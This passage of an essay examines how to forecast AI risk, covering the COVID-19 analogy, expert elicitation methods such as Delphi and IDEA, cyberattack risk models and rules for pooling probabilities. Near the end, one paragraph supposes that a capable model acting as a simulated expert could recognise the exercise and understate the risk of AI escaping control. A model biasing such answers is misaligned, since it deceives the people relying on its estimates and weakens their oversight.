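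In the AI Digest survey, too, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that three of the project's own staff, who take the danger of AI very seriously, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. People with alarming views can therefore make accurate forecasts a year ahead, although respondents with longer timelines did just as well overall.

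These results mean that neither side of the risk debate can yet cite its forecasting record as evidence that it is right. They don't show that both sides are equally likely to be right, or that forecasting skill is useless for long-term questions. A small set of questions measures skill poorly, which makes real relationships look weaker than they are. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that a study of 169 people can distinguish from zero. Most of the 38 questions also had little to do with whether people could control a very capable AI.

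The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Such questions are closer to the dispute about risk, but they are still more about AI's capabilities than its effects on people.

Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its risks. Someone who thought catastrophe unlikely because they expected slow progress should now raise their estimate. But using the median risk estimates under slow and rapid progress that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026, moving 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress adds only 1.6 points to the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial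 collaboration already expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work this century, but considered an existential catastrophe very unlikely. Faster progress is therefore little evidence against their views on capability, although it weakens their expectation that people would stay in charge for centuries.

Some capabilities are more closely connected to harm than others. AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI raised it. They underestimated how much AI could help people without expert training. But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, and a forecast of deaths also depends on how many people would try and how well safeguards would stop them.

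## Where does the comparison between the pandemic and AI hold, and where does it fail?

The best-known comparison between AI and the pandemic is about ignored warnings. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when stockpiling supplies seemed odd and the world was about three weeks from changing completely. He believed AI was now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay had more than 55 million views in a day. The essay was mainly about jobs, but others have used the same comparison to argue about catastrophe.

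Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, compared the pandemic to a slow AI takeoff in mid-2020 in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over several years, which should give governments time to learn from early accidents. Krakovna doubted that governments would use that time. Western governments had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. She expected people to keep calling AI risk "overblown" until it was too late.

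Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared AI to the pandemic in a widely read 2024 essay about how soon AI would match human intelligence. He recalled that in early 2020 "all I could do is buy masks and short the market", according to Sharon Goldman's 2025 profile of him in Fortune.

Critics answered Shumer within days. TBPN's *AI Is Not Covid* objects that infections followed a logistic curve, which levels off, rather than growing exponentially forever. Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims*, accepts that AI is advancing fast but calls the analogy "fundamentally wrong" because a virus forces everyone to respond at about the same time, whereas AI affects most workplaces only as fast as organisations adopt it. Frazier and Chilson (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening in AI, but That's the Only Thing*, argue that people should pursue AI as an opportunity rather than wait it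 out like an epidemic.

Other writers use the pandemic to argue the opposite. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) accepts that both dangers are real but accuses politicians of exploiting them before elections. Strom's *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up* (2026) makes a similar charge. Both are partisan opinion pieces about the motives of people who raise the alarm, and they offer little evidence about AI. But people who think governments overreacted in 2020 will take the comparison as a reason to ignore warnings about AI.

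### Seven features compared

| Feature | COVID-19 in early 2020 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Infections doubled about every three days | Some measures of ability double within months |
| Measurement | Tests missed most infections | Benchmarks measure ability better than safety |
| Effect of forecasts on events | Warnings slowed the spread | Warnings can encourage caution or a race |
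| Experts' stake | Mostly reputation and research funding | Often salaries, shares or a company |
| Past cases | SARS and several influenza pandemics | None that both sides accept |
| Causal theory | Equations tested on earlier epidemics | No agreed theory |
| Time until an error shows | Days or weeks | Decades, for a forecast about 2100 |

Shumer's comparison works best on growth, since forecasters underestimated compound growth in both cases. But AI's slower growth gives officials more time to check the evidence. If infections double every three days, a government that waits three weeks faces 128 times as many, whereas a measure of AI ability that doubles every four months rises by only about 13% in that time.

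TBPN is right about the logistic curve, but all growth levels off eventually. Modellers in 2020 could estimate where an uncontrolled epidemic would level off, because it would run short of people to infect after reaching about 80% of the population. They could also estimate deaths by multiplying infections by a fatality rate of roughly 1%. Nobody has a similar estimate of where AI's abilities will level off, or a rate for converting ability into harm.

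Both the early pandemic and AI have been poorly measured. Shumer complains that most people judge AI by free versions that are more than a year out of date, much as officials in March 2020 judged the epidemic by confirmed cases. Antibody tests later showed roughly how many people the virus had infected, but no test yet shows how reliably an AI system's aims will hold up in situations its developers haven't tried.

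Forecasts about epidemics and AI can both affect what happens, though not always in the same direction. A frightening epidemic forecast makes people stay at home, which slows the virus. A forecast of very powerful AI can persuade a government to regulate it, but can also attract investors and convince rival countries that they must build it first. Goldman reports that some people who agreed with Aschenbrenner's arguments disapproved of him for stoking a race between the US and China.

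Aschenbrenner also started a hedge fund that bets on AI, and a spokesperson told Goldman that almost all of his net worth was in it. It seems better to discount the particular claims a speaker profits from than to treat people who work in the industry as less reliable commentators on AI, as Ball (2026) does in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. An AI company gains when investors think its product is powerful but loses when regulators think it is dangerous. Shumer and Aschenbrenner both benefit if people believe AI will be powerful, so their word on that point deserves less weight.

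The comparison is weakest on past cases, theory and feedback. Epidemiologists could study both SARS and influenza, even if they disagreed about which one the new virus resembled more. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that trend would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about. The US experts whom McAndrew and Reich surveyed could check each forecast of weekly cases against the count a few days later, while someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 gets no such feedback.

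### Warnings that came to little

February 2020 is a persuasive example partly because we know how it ended, but experts have also overestimated outbreaks. In July 2009, the UK government's planning figures for swine flu ranged from 3,100 deaths to a reasonable worst case of 65,000. The higher figure was based on 30% of the population falling ill and 0.35% of those people dying. The final count was 457 deaths, so even the lowest figure was almost seven times too high.

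Neither the planners in 2009 nor the forecasters in 2020 could see mild infections. In 2009 this made swine flu look deadlier than it was, because doctors mostly counted people ill enough to seek help. In 2020 it made the epidemic look smaller than it was. Incomplete data can bias forecasts in either direction, so knowing that AI is hard to measure doesn't tell us whether current estimates of the risk are too high or too low.

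In September 2014 the CDC projected that, without further efforts to control Ebola, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported ones. They had reported about 19,000 by then. The gap isn't simply an error, because this was a scenario projection, like Imperial's figure of 510,000 UK deaths, and the response to Ebola grew enormously that autumn. WHO's response team projected only six weeks ahead and was still too high. It projected about 20,000 cases in three countries by early November if control did not improve, and roughly 13,000 were reported.

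People called the swine flu warnings overblown too, and they were largely right. If people dismiss true and false warnings about equally often, the fact that many people now dismiss warnings about AI is not evidence for or against those warnings.

WHO had declared five international emergencies before COVID-19, and none had caused disruption on a comparable scale. A standard rule for estimating a chance from a short record adds one success and one failure to the count, which here gives one in seven, or about 14%. An adviser who used only that record in January 2020 would have said that the new outbreak would probably not become a global disaster. That forecast would have been reasonable, even though a disaster followed.

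A 14% chance was still enough to justify preparing. The UK spent about £1.2 billion on swine flu, and COVID-19 later cost its government more than £300 billion. If spending another £1.2 billion on preparation could have cut the cost of COVID-19 by a tenth, it would have been worthwhile at any probability above 4%. With AI, the same reasoning supports cheap precautions much more clearly than expensive ones, such as a long halt to development.

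### Who was early in 2020

People often say that outsiders saw what the experts missed in February 2020, and some outsiders were early. On 26 January, Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Joseph Norman urged governments to restrict travel. Four days later, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan asked on Twitter whether this was the pandemic that health experts had been warning about for years.

But specialists were just as early. On 28 January, two former senior US health officials, Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, called in a leading newspaper for action to prevent an American epidemic. On 31 January, a University of Hong Kong team estimated in a leading medical journal that the virus had infected about 76,000 people in Wuhan by 25 January, when China had confirmed about 2,000 cases. It warned that large outbreaks in other major cities might be inevitable.

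Many clever people misjudged the pandemic early on. On 28 February Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for his work on how people misjudge risk, wrote that many people were more scared of the virus than they had reason to be. Michael Levitt, a Nobel-winning chemist, did better at first. In February he predicted that China would end up with about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths, very close to the count in mid-March. He then said he would be surprised if Israel had more than ten deaths, but it had over 3,000 by the end of the year. Levitt expected growth to keep slowing in both countries, but China already had an extremely strict lockdown.

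One correct prediction is weak evidence of skill. Suppose 1,000 people make predictions about a new outbreak. Fifty have real insight and an 80% chance of being right, while the other 950 have a 10% chance of being right by luck. About 135 people will be right, 95 of them by luck. If those 135 then make a prediction about an unrelated event with the same chances, about 32 skilled people and 10 lucky ones will be right again. A person who has been right once is therefore about 30% likely to be skilled, and a person who has been right both times is about 77% likely to be.

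Srinivasan's next famous prediction was a bet in March 2023 that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. The price never came close. Someone who warns about every outbreak will be right about the worst one, so to tell skill from luck, a reader needs a forecaster's dated predictions, including the ones that failed and any correct predictions that an outbreak would fizzle out.

Aschenbrenner's record has the same problem. Aaronson mentioned in *Situational Awareness* that Aschenbrenner had foreseen the lockdowns and the AI boom before most people did. Foreseeing the lockdowns shows little about his judgment of AI. His fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025, but some observers suspected that good timing explained the gain, partly because the fund had bet heavily on Intel before the US government invested in the company. His published AI predictions are better evidence. *How did Leopold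 do?*, a review from March 2026, found that investment was ahead of his predictions, benchmark scores broadly matched them, and the government's response was behind them.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops a company from openly releasing an AI model because of a 10% chance of extinction, it must be able to explain where the 10% came from.

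Forecasters usually justify a probability with a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

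Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur, because the same physics governs both. But AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

A forecaster who lacks both can still ask people to trust a good track record. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past scores can't settle disputes over AI risk, because they hardly penalise people who exaggerate rare dangers. In one such dispute, at the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a high estimate among AI specialists (the 75th percentile, 12%) was at least 100 times a low one among superforecasters (the 25th percentile). Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never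 goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first has the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

Those numbers make the problem look worse than it needs to be. The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If they answered the same questions, and every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,500 questions would be enough for the log score. A large platform could manage that many. The results would still not show that skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI, which is the more important part of the objection.

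Similar objections returned in September 2026, after Anthropic's Evan Hubinger drew wide attention with his estimate of more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote that no data support such figures, and Axios (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that there was no scientific way to determine the odds. Even some people who are very worried about AI agree. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

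### Replies to the objection

Supporters of forecasting reply that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The safeguard is worth its cost if that chance is above 0.1%, so a minister who rejects it as poor value is implicitly assuming that the chance is lower.

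This reply is good but limited, because a minister could reject the safeguard without committing to any probability. The minister could argue, as Narayanan and Kapoor actually do, that it restricts people's freedom without a reason they could accept. Even then, knowing that the break-even point is 0.1% helps, since an adviser may be able to judge whether the risk is above or below that without giving an exact figure.

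Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also depends on a view of the risk. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked whether policies should help in that case too. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. That comparison may be a good one, but it depends on their choice of past cases, which people who expect AI to surpass human intelligence would reject.

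Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This rule is reasonable when a measure has large downsides and is hard to reverse, but the dispute over masks showed that waiting for proof before recommending a measure with small downsides can do serious harm.

Another of the essay's readers noticed that pandemic modellers were more explicit than most AI forecasters about how they assumed people would respond. Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that people would do nothing. Most estimates of AI extinction risk do not state how much effort developers and governments will put into safety, so a low estimate could mean either that AI is not very dangerous or that people will work hard to make it safe. Forecasters can fix this by giving separate estimates for different policies, as some recent surveys of AI experts have begun to do.

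Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, takes a position between the two sides. The paper argues that researchers can study how human extinction might happen, test parts of the argument and ask experts, even without a past case. But it also argues that forecasters should state their assumptions and explain what would change their minds.

Scoring forecasts of smaller disasters is one way to get feedback sooner. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chances that AI will cause losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to a tenth of the world's population. The systems put the chance of the largest disaster at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Small disasters should happen often enough to test the forecasts. But they help predict large ones only if both have similar causes, as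 small and large asteroid impacts do. A record of fatal errors by medical software would do little to help estimate the chance that AI systems escape human control.

On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against putting a single extinction percentage into a cost-benefit calculation. The good short-range forecasts of 2020 do not undermine this case, because those forecasters had past cases, theory and feedback that are not available for estimating extinction risk. The argument is much weaker against forecasts of nearer events, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, and it is no reason to prefer a low extinction estimate to a high one.

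### What carries over to AI

The findings about how people judge uncertainty carry over best to AI. Experts gave ranges that were too narrow in 2020, as professionals in many other fields do, so there is no reason to expect AI specialists to do better. In any field, people who share information make the same mistakes, and a committee that gives one official answer can hide an even split among its members.

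It is less certain that Krakovna's lesson about institutions applies to AI. Most governments took about two months to act on the virus, which would be quick for AI if the danger builds up over years. Officials can also stop a dangerous AI system from being released, whereas in 2020 the virus was already spreading. But deaths eventually forced governments to act, and AI might not produce such an obvious signal in time. Krakovna later added that governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. Practice on smaller AI accidents might likewise help governments respond faster to later dangers, provided these resemble the earlier ones.

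The pandemic gives much less support for trusting a first estimate of AI risk and correcting it later. New data exposed SAGE's mistaken doubling time within days. An equally large mistake in a forecast of AI catastrophe could affect policy for decades, so an adviser on AI has more reason to give a wide range at the start.

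## How should experts be asked?

An expert's answer depends partly on how the question is asked. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they were asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they were asked to answer in the form "1 in X" and saw how likely some other events were, such as being struck by lightning. The survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it doesn't show which mattered more. The institute couldn't have used any formula for combining answers to find out which version was closer to what people believed.

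### Whom to invite

Researchers usually prefer a varied group to a single expert because its members can share information and test one another's reasoning, as *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains. Such a group is hard to assemble for AI risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of how much AI would help criminals create malware. The researchers invited 20 specialists, and 11 accepted. Two couldn't attend, two left early, and the researchers excluded two who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts for a larger study, reported in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and recruited nine.

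In a small panel, one unusual member can noticeably shift the average. Experts who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. Organisers should report how many people they invited, and could ask those who decline for one quick estimate to see whether their answers differ from the panel's.

### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

The research organisation RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and it is now the standard way to question a group of experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how it works. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names and sends everyone a summary, including the arguments behind unusually high or low answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle.

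The IDEA protocol is a newer form of Delphi with two rounds of estimates and a discussion between them:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and answers alone.
2. Discuss: the experts see all the first answers, without names, and talk about why they differ.
3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second answer.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second answers with a formula.

The experts don't have to agree at the end. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues, sought a shared understanding of the terms but not consensus on the scores. It kept the scores anonymous in both rounds to stop peer pressure from distorting them. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide for people who run trials of treatments for rare diseases, recommends showing the first answers in anonymous charts because experts might otherwise defer to senior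 colleagues.

Answering alone first also leaves a record of what each expert thought before hearing the others, which SAGE's minutes from March 2020 lack.

### A question in four steps

For each quantity, an expert using the full IDEA format answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

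Asking for the extremes first makes experts consider how things could turn out unusually well or badly before they settle on a number. The UK survey of April 2020 instead started with the best estimate. The last step means experts don't have to work out a range for a fixed confidence level such as 90%. According to *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, formats like this can also get numbers from experts who would otherwise avoid giving any.

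Because experts choose their own confidence levels, an analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. A simple way is to stretch each side of the range in proportion:

new low = best − (best − low) × target level / stated confidence

new high = best + (high − best) × target level / stated confidence

Suppose an expert expects 20 attacks, gives a range of 10 to 40 and is 50% confident in it. Rescaling the range to 80% confidence gives 4 to 52. This method is rough and can produce impossible results, such as a negative number of attacks. In the larger cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers and ruled out impossible values.

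### Do these procedures improve accuracy?

There is some evidence that structured methods such as Delphi and IDEA improve expert forecasts. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information improved Delphi-style forecasts, and early studies in which IDEA did well compared with prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA helped experts predict which research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Developers of IDEA wrote that article, so independent tests would be more convincing. Other scientists could check those predictions by repeating the experiments, but no one can test a forecast of an AI catastrophe that way.

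The malware pilot shows that discussion can fix some problems and make others worse. The experts saw five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, they estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if it had a language model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The researchers told them the chance without AI was 25%. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer alone, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

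On the first puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, probably because it cleared up a misunderstanding. But the experts were in two separate groups, and on the fourth puzzle, discussion pushed the groups further apart.

| | First estimates | Second estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between the group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

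Both groups had the same material. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought real malware development was much messier than solving puzzles. Anyone who had seen only one group's second answers would have thought the experts largely agreed. Five people are too few to show how often this happens, but an easy precaution is to run at least two groups and let each read the other's reasons before giving a final estimate.

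### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's progress scenarios

Even a careful procedure fails if people answer different questions. In its first survey, in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%.

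The survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. This is a forecast of a vote share, which can differ a lot from the probability of the scenario. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it by mistake if it did not. The expected share is then 26%, which is the best answer because the organisers scored by squared error. If they had scored by absolute error, the best answer would have been 10%. Probably few respondents did this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and one, a superforecaster, later admitted misreading the question.

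After readers objected, the institute revised its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Asking about the panel made sense because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, whereas anyone can count votes. But the survey should also have asked for each expert's own probability for the rapid scenario. The question about the panel would have been better if it had asked how likely "rapid" was to be the most common choice, because the answer would be a probability and could still be scored.

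The options caused a separate problem, since even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought AI had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching that scenario by 2030, while others said it already had. Both would have had to treat "slow" as the closest match. The dispute concerned one of 18 questions and does not undermine the rest of the survey, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

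### Splitting a question into parts

Decomposition means dividing a hard question into smaller ones and calculating the answer from the parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks with four quantities:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divide the chance of success into steps, each conditional on the step before. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting into a network and, once inside, a 40% chance of running malicious code, the chance of doing both is 20%.

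Asking about each quantity separately can reveal effects that an overall question would hide. If AI raises each of the four quantities by half, no single change looks dramatic, but the expected damage, which is their product, rises about fivefold. Errors multiply in the same way, so a panel that underestimates every quantity by 30% will put the total at less than a quarter of its true value.

Murray and colleagues give other reasons not to split a question too finely. A list of steps always leaves out some ways an attack could succeed, and an expert judging the whole attack might have allowed for them. Experts may also imagine different methods for the same step, so the combined result may not describe any realistic attack. Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a step when there are data on how often attackers complete it but not on how they do so.

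To estimate AI's effect on each quantity, the researchers use conditional questions like those in the malware pilot. These questions separate the dispute over how soon AI will reach a given ability from the dispute over what effects it would have, since people who disagree about the timing may still agree about the effects. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can test its ability and look up the panel's estimate for that level. However, as with the 2020 forecasts for states that might reopen, nobody can score an answer whose condition never occurs.

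The condition needs careful wording. Some experts in the pilot asked whether it meant that the model could solve a puzzle once or consistently. The later method defines the hardest solvable task as the hardest one the model completes more than 90% of the time.

The pilot's experts thought that the language models of early 2025 would raise the chance of creating malware from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. In the larger study, the best AI available in autumn 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of the nine kinds of attack covered. But human experts estimated AI's effect on only one kind, ransomware against smaller businesses, and language models estimated the rest. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

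### One question, rewritten

The question "Will AI cause a catastrophic cyberattack?" has no deadline, no definition of "catastrophic" and no test of whether AI was the cause, so two experts with identical beliefs could answer 5% and 50%. The version below adds a date, a threshold and an indicator with a deadline three years before the main question's.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Main question | Before 1 January 2031, will a cyberattack in which the attackers used AI to find or exploit a weakness cause at least $10 billion in losses? |
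| Evidence | For losses, the median of insurers' published estimates a year after the attack; for AI's role, a public finding by a national cybersecurity agency |
| Near-term indicator | Before 1 January 2028, will such an attack cause at least $1 billion in losses? |
| Conditional question | How likely is the main event if the indicator occurs, and how likely if it does not? |

The parts also let a facilitator check each expert's answers for consistency. Suppose an expert gives the indicator a 30% chance, and gives the main event a 20% chance if the indicator occurs and 5% if it does not. The overall chance should then be 9.5%. If the expert answered the main question with 25%, they should reconsider at least one of the numbers.

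The weakest part of this wording is the condition about AI's role. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop with 22 experts, notes that databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI contributed. The question could therefore resolve as "no" after an attack that AI made possible, much as the Millennium Prize question will probably resolve as "no" despite the proofs. A second question about losses of this size from any cyberattack would help, because it would reveal an unexpected rise in the total even if nobody could prove AI's role.

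### Scarce experts and high costs

Good elicitation takes time and can be expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically lasts three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. A US assessment of five nuclear power plants, published in 1990, used several hundred experts and took years. In the larger cybersecurity study, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability for the ransomware model alone. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so experts had to give 200 numbers per round. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of ability for one quantity. These answers may reflect considered views, tiredness or confusion.

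Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that useful estimates required people who understood both AI and the field at risk, and that such people were rare. Some suggested superforecasters as partial substitutes, while others doubted that generalists could judge how much a particular AI ability would help with one step of an attack. More detailed models also require more judgments about how their parts are related. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be linked from ten to 45. Most current models leave out these links, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

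Jackson and colleagues argue that researchers rely on expert judgment partly because existing tests of AI measure the wrong things. The malware pilot supports this, since its two groups disagreed mainly about what a puzzle score meant for real attacks. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI, would probably do more to settle that disagreement than more rounds of discussion.

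### Language models as panellists

Language models could make elicitation much cheaper. Lorenz and Fritz gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer, and ran them through a Delphi process with another copy as facilitator. To test accuracy, they first hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked single-round panels to estimate it from the other agents' scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models of 2025, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when the other agents' average was used as the estimate. The panels' ranges were less reliable and contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

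The researchers also repeated the malware pilot. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Nobody knows whether Group A was right, so the smaller gap doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was accurate. In the larger cybersecurity study, Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, resembled the more cautious human experts. Their probabilities for the ransomware model were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

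Giving one model several roles does not produce several independent experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, different roles on the same model initially differed by 2.4 points per task, but by only 0.5 points after reading the facilitator's summary. The same role on different models still differed by 4.4 points. An organiser who wants a realistic spread of opinion should therefore use several models and keep their first answers.

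Simulated panels already seem useful for finding faults in a question before scarce human experts see it. In the ransomware briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing, which was about $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median. Simulated panels can also repeat a study when new evidence appears. When the researchers reran a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels and added newer observations, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11–28%.

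Letting language models replace people in estimates of AI risk is harder to justify. AI has probably matched skilled human forecasters on questions with known outcomes, but those results don't show that it can judge an unprecedented catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues warn that the estimates would be circular, because they would come from the same kind of system as those being assessed. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the exercise and bias its answers. That concern is strongest for questions about whether AI will escape human control, since a model with the wrong aims could have a reason to understate the danger.

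## How should divergent answers be combined and weighted?

In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the group concerned about AI ended with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. The sceptics' median was 0.12%. Averaging the two figures gives about 10.1%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 1.7%. These are by far the two most studied ways of combining probabilities, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). A government that had decided to act on any risk above 5% would act if it used the average but not if it used the geometric mean.

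### What each rule assumes

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that this is exactly right when only one of several situations applies and each expert's probability is correct for one of them. Suppose a question about Cambridge could mean the English city or the American one. If both readings are equally likely, and a claim is 30% likely to be true of one city and 80% of the other, the pooled probability is 55%.

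The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if the number of experts is even. It makes sense when most answers scatter around the truth and a few are careless, because an extreme answer moves it no further than a moderate one on the same side. It works badly when experts form two clusters with nobody in between.

The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability into odds, *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), and then combines them:

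pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *oₙ*)^(1/*n*)

The two groups' odds are 0.25 and 0.0012. Their product is 0.0003, and its square root gives combined odds of 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the same calculation as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Each independent piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log odds, so the rule in effect averages the experts' evidence. The rule suits cases where a very low probability reflects strong evidence.

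For example, suppose one of three pipes is leaking. One plumber has inspected pipe A and gives it a 1% chance, and another has inspected pipe B and gives it 1%. Each splits the remaining 99% equally between the other two pipes. The linear pool gives pipe C 49.5%, as each plumber did. The geometric mean, rescaled so that the three chances add up to 100%, gives pipe C 78%.

The correct answer is 96%, if all three pipes were equally suspect at the start. The inspections are separate pieces of evidence, and the geometric mean counts each at only half strength. Extremising tries to make up for this by pushing the combined forecast away from 50%:

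pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *oₙ*)^(*d*/*n*), with *d* greater than 1

Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that weighted averages need to be extremized because they do not combine the different information that forecasters hold. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm.

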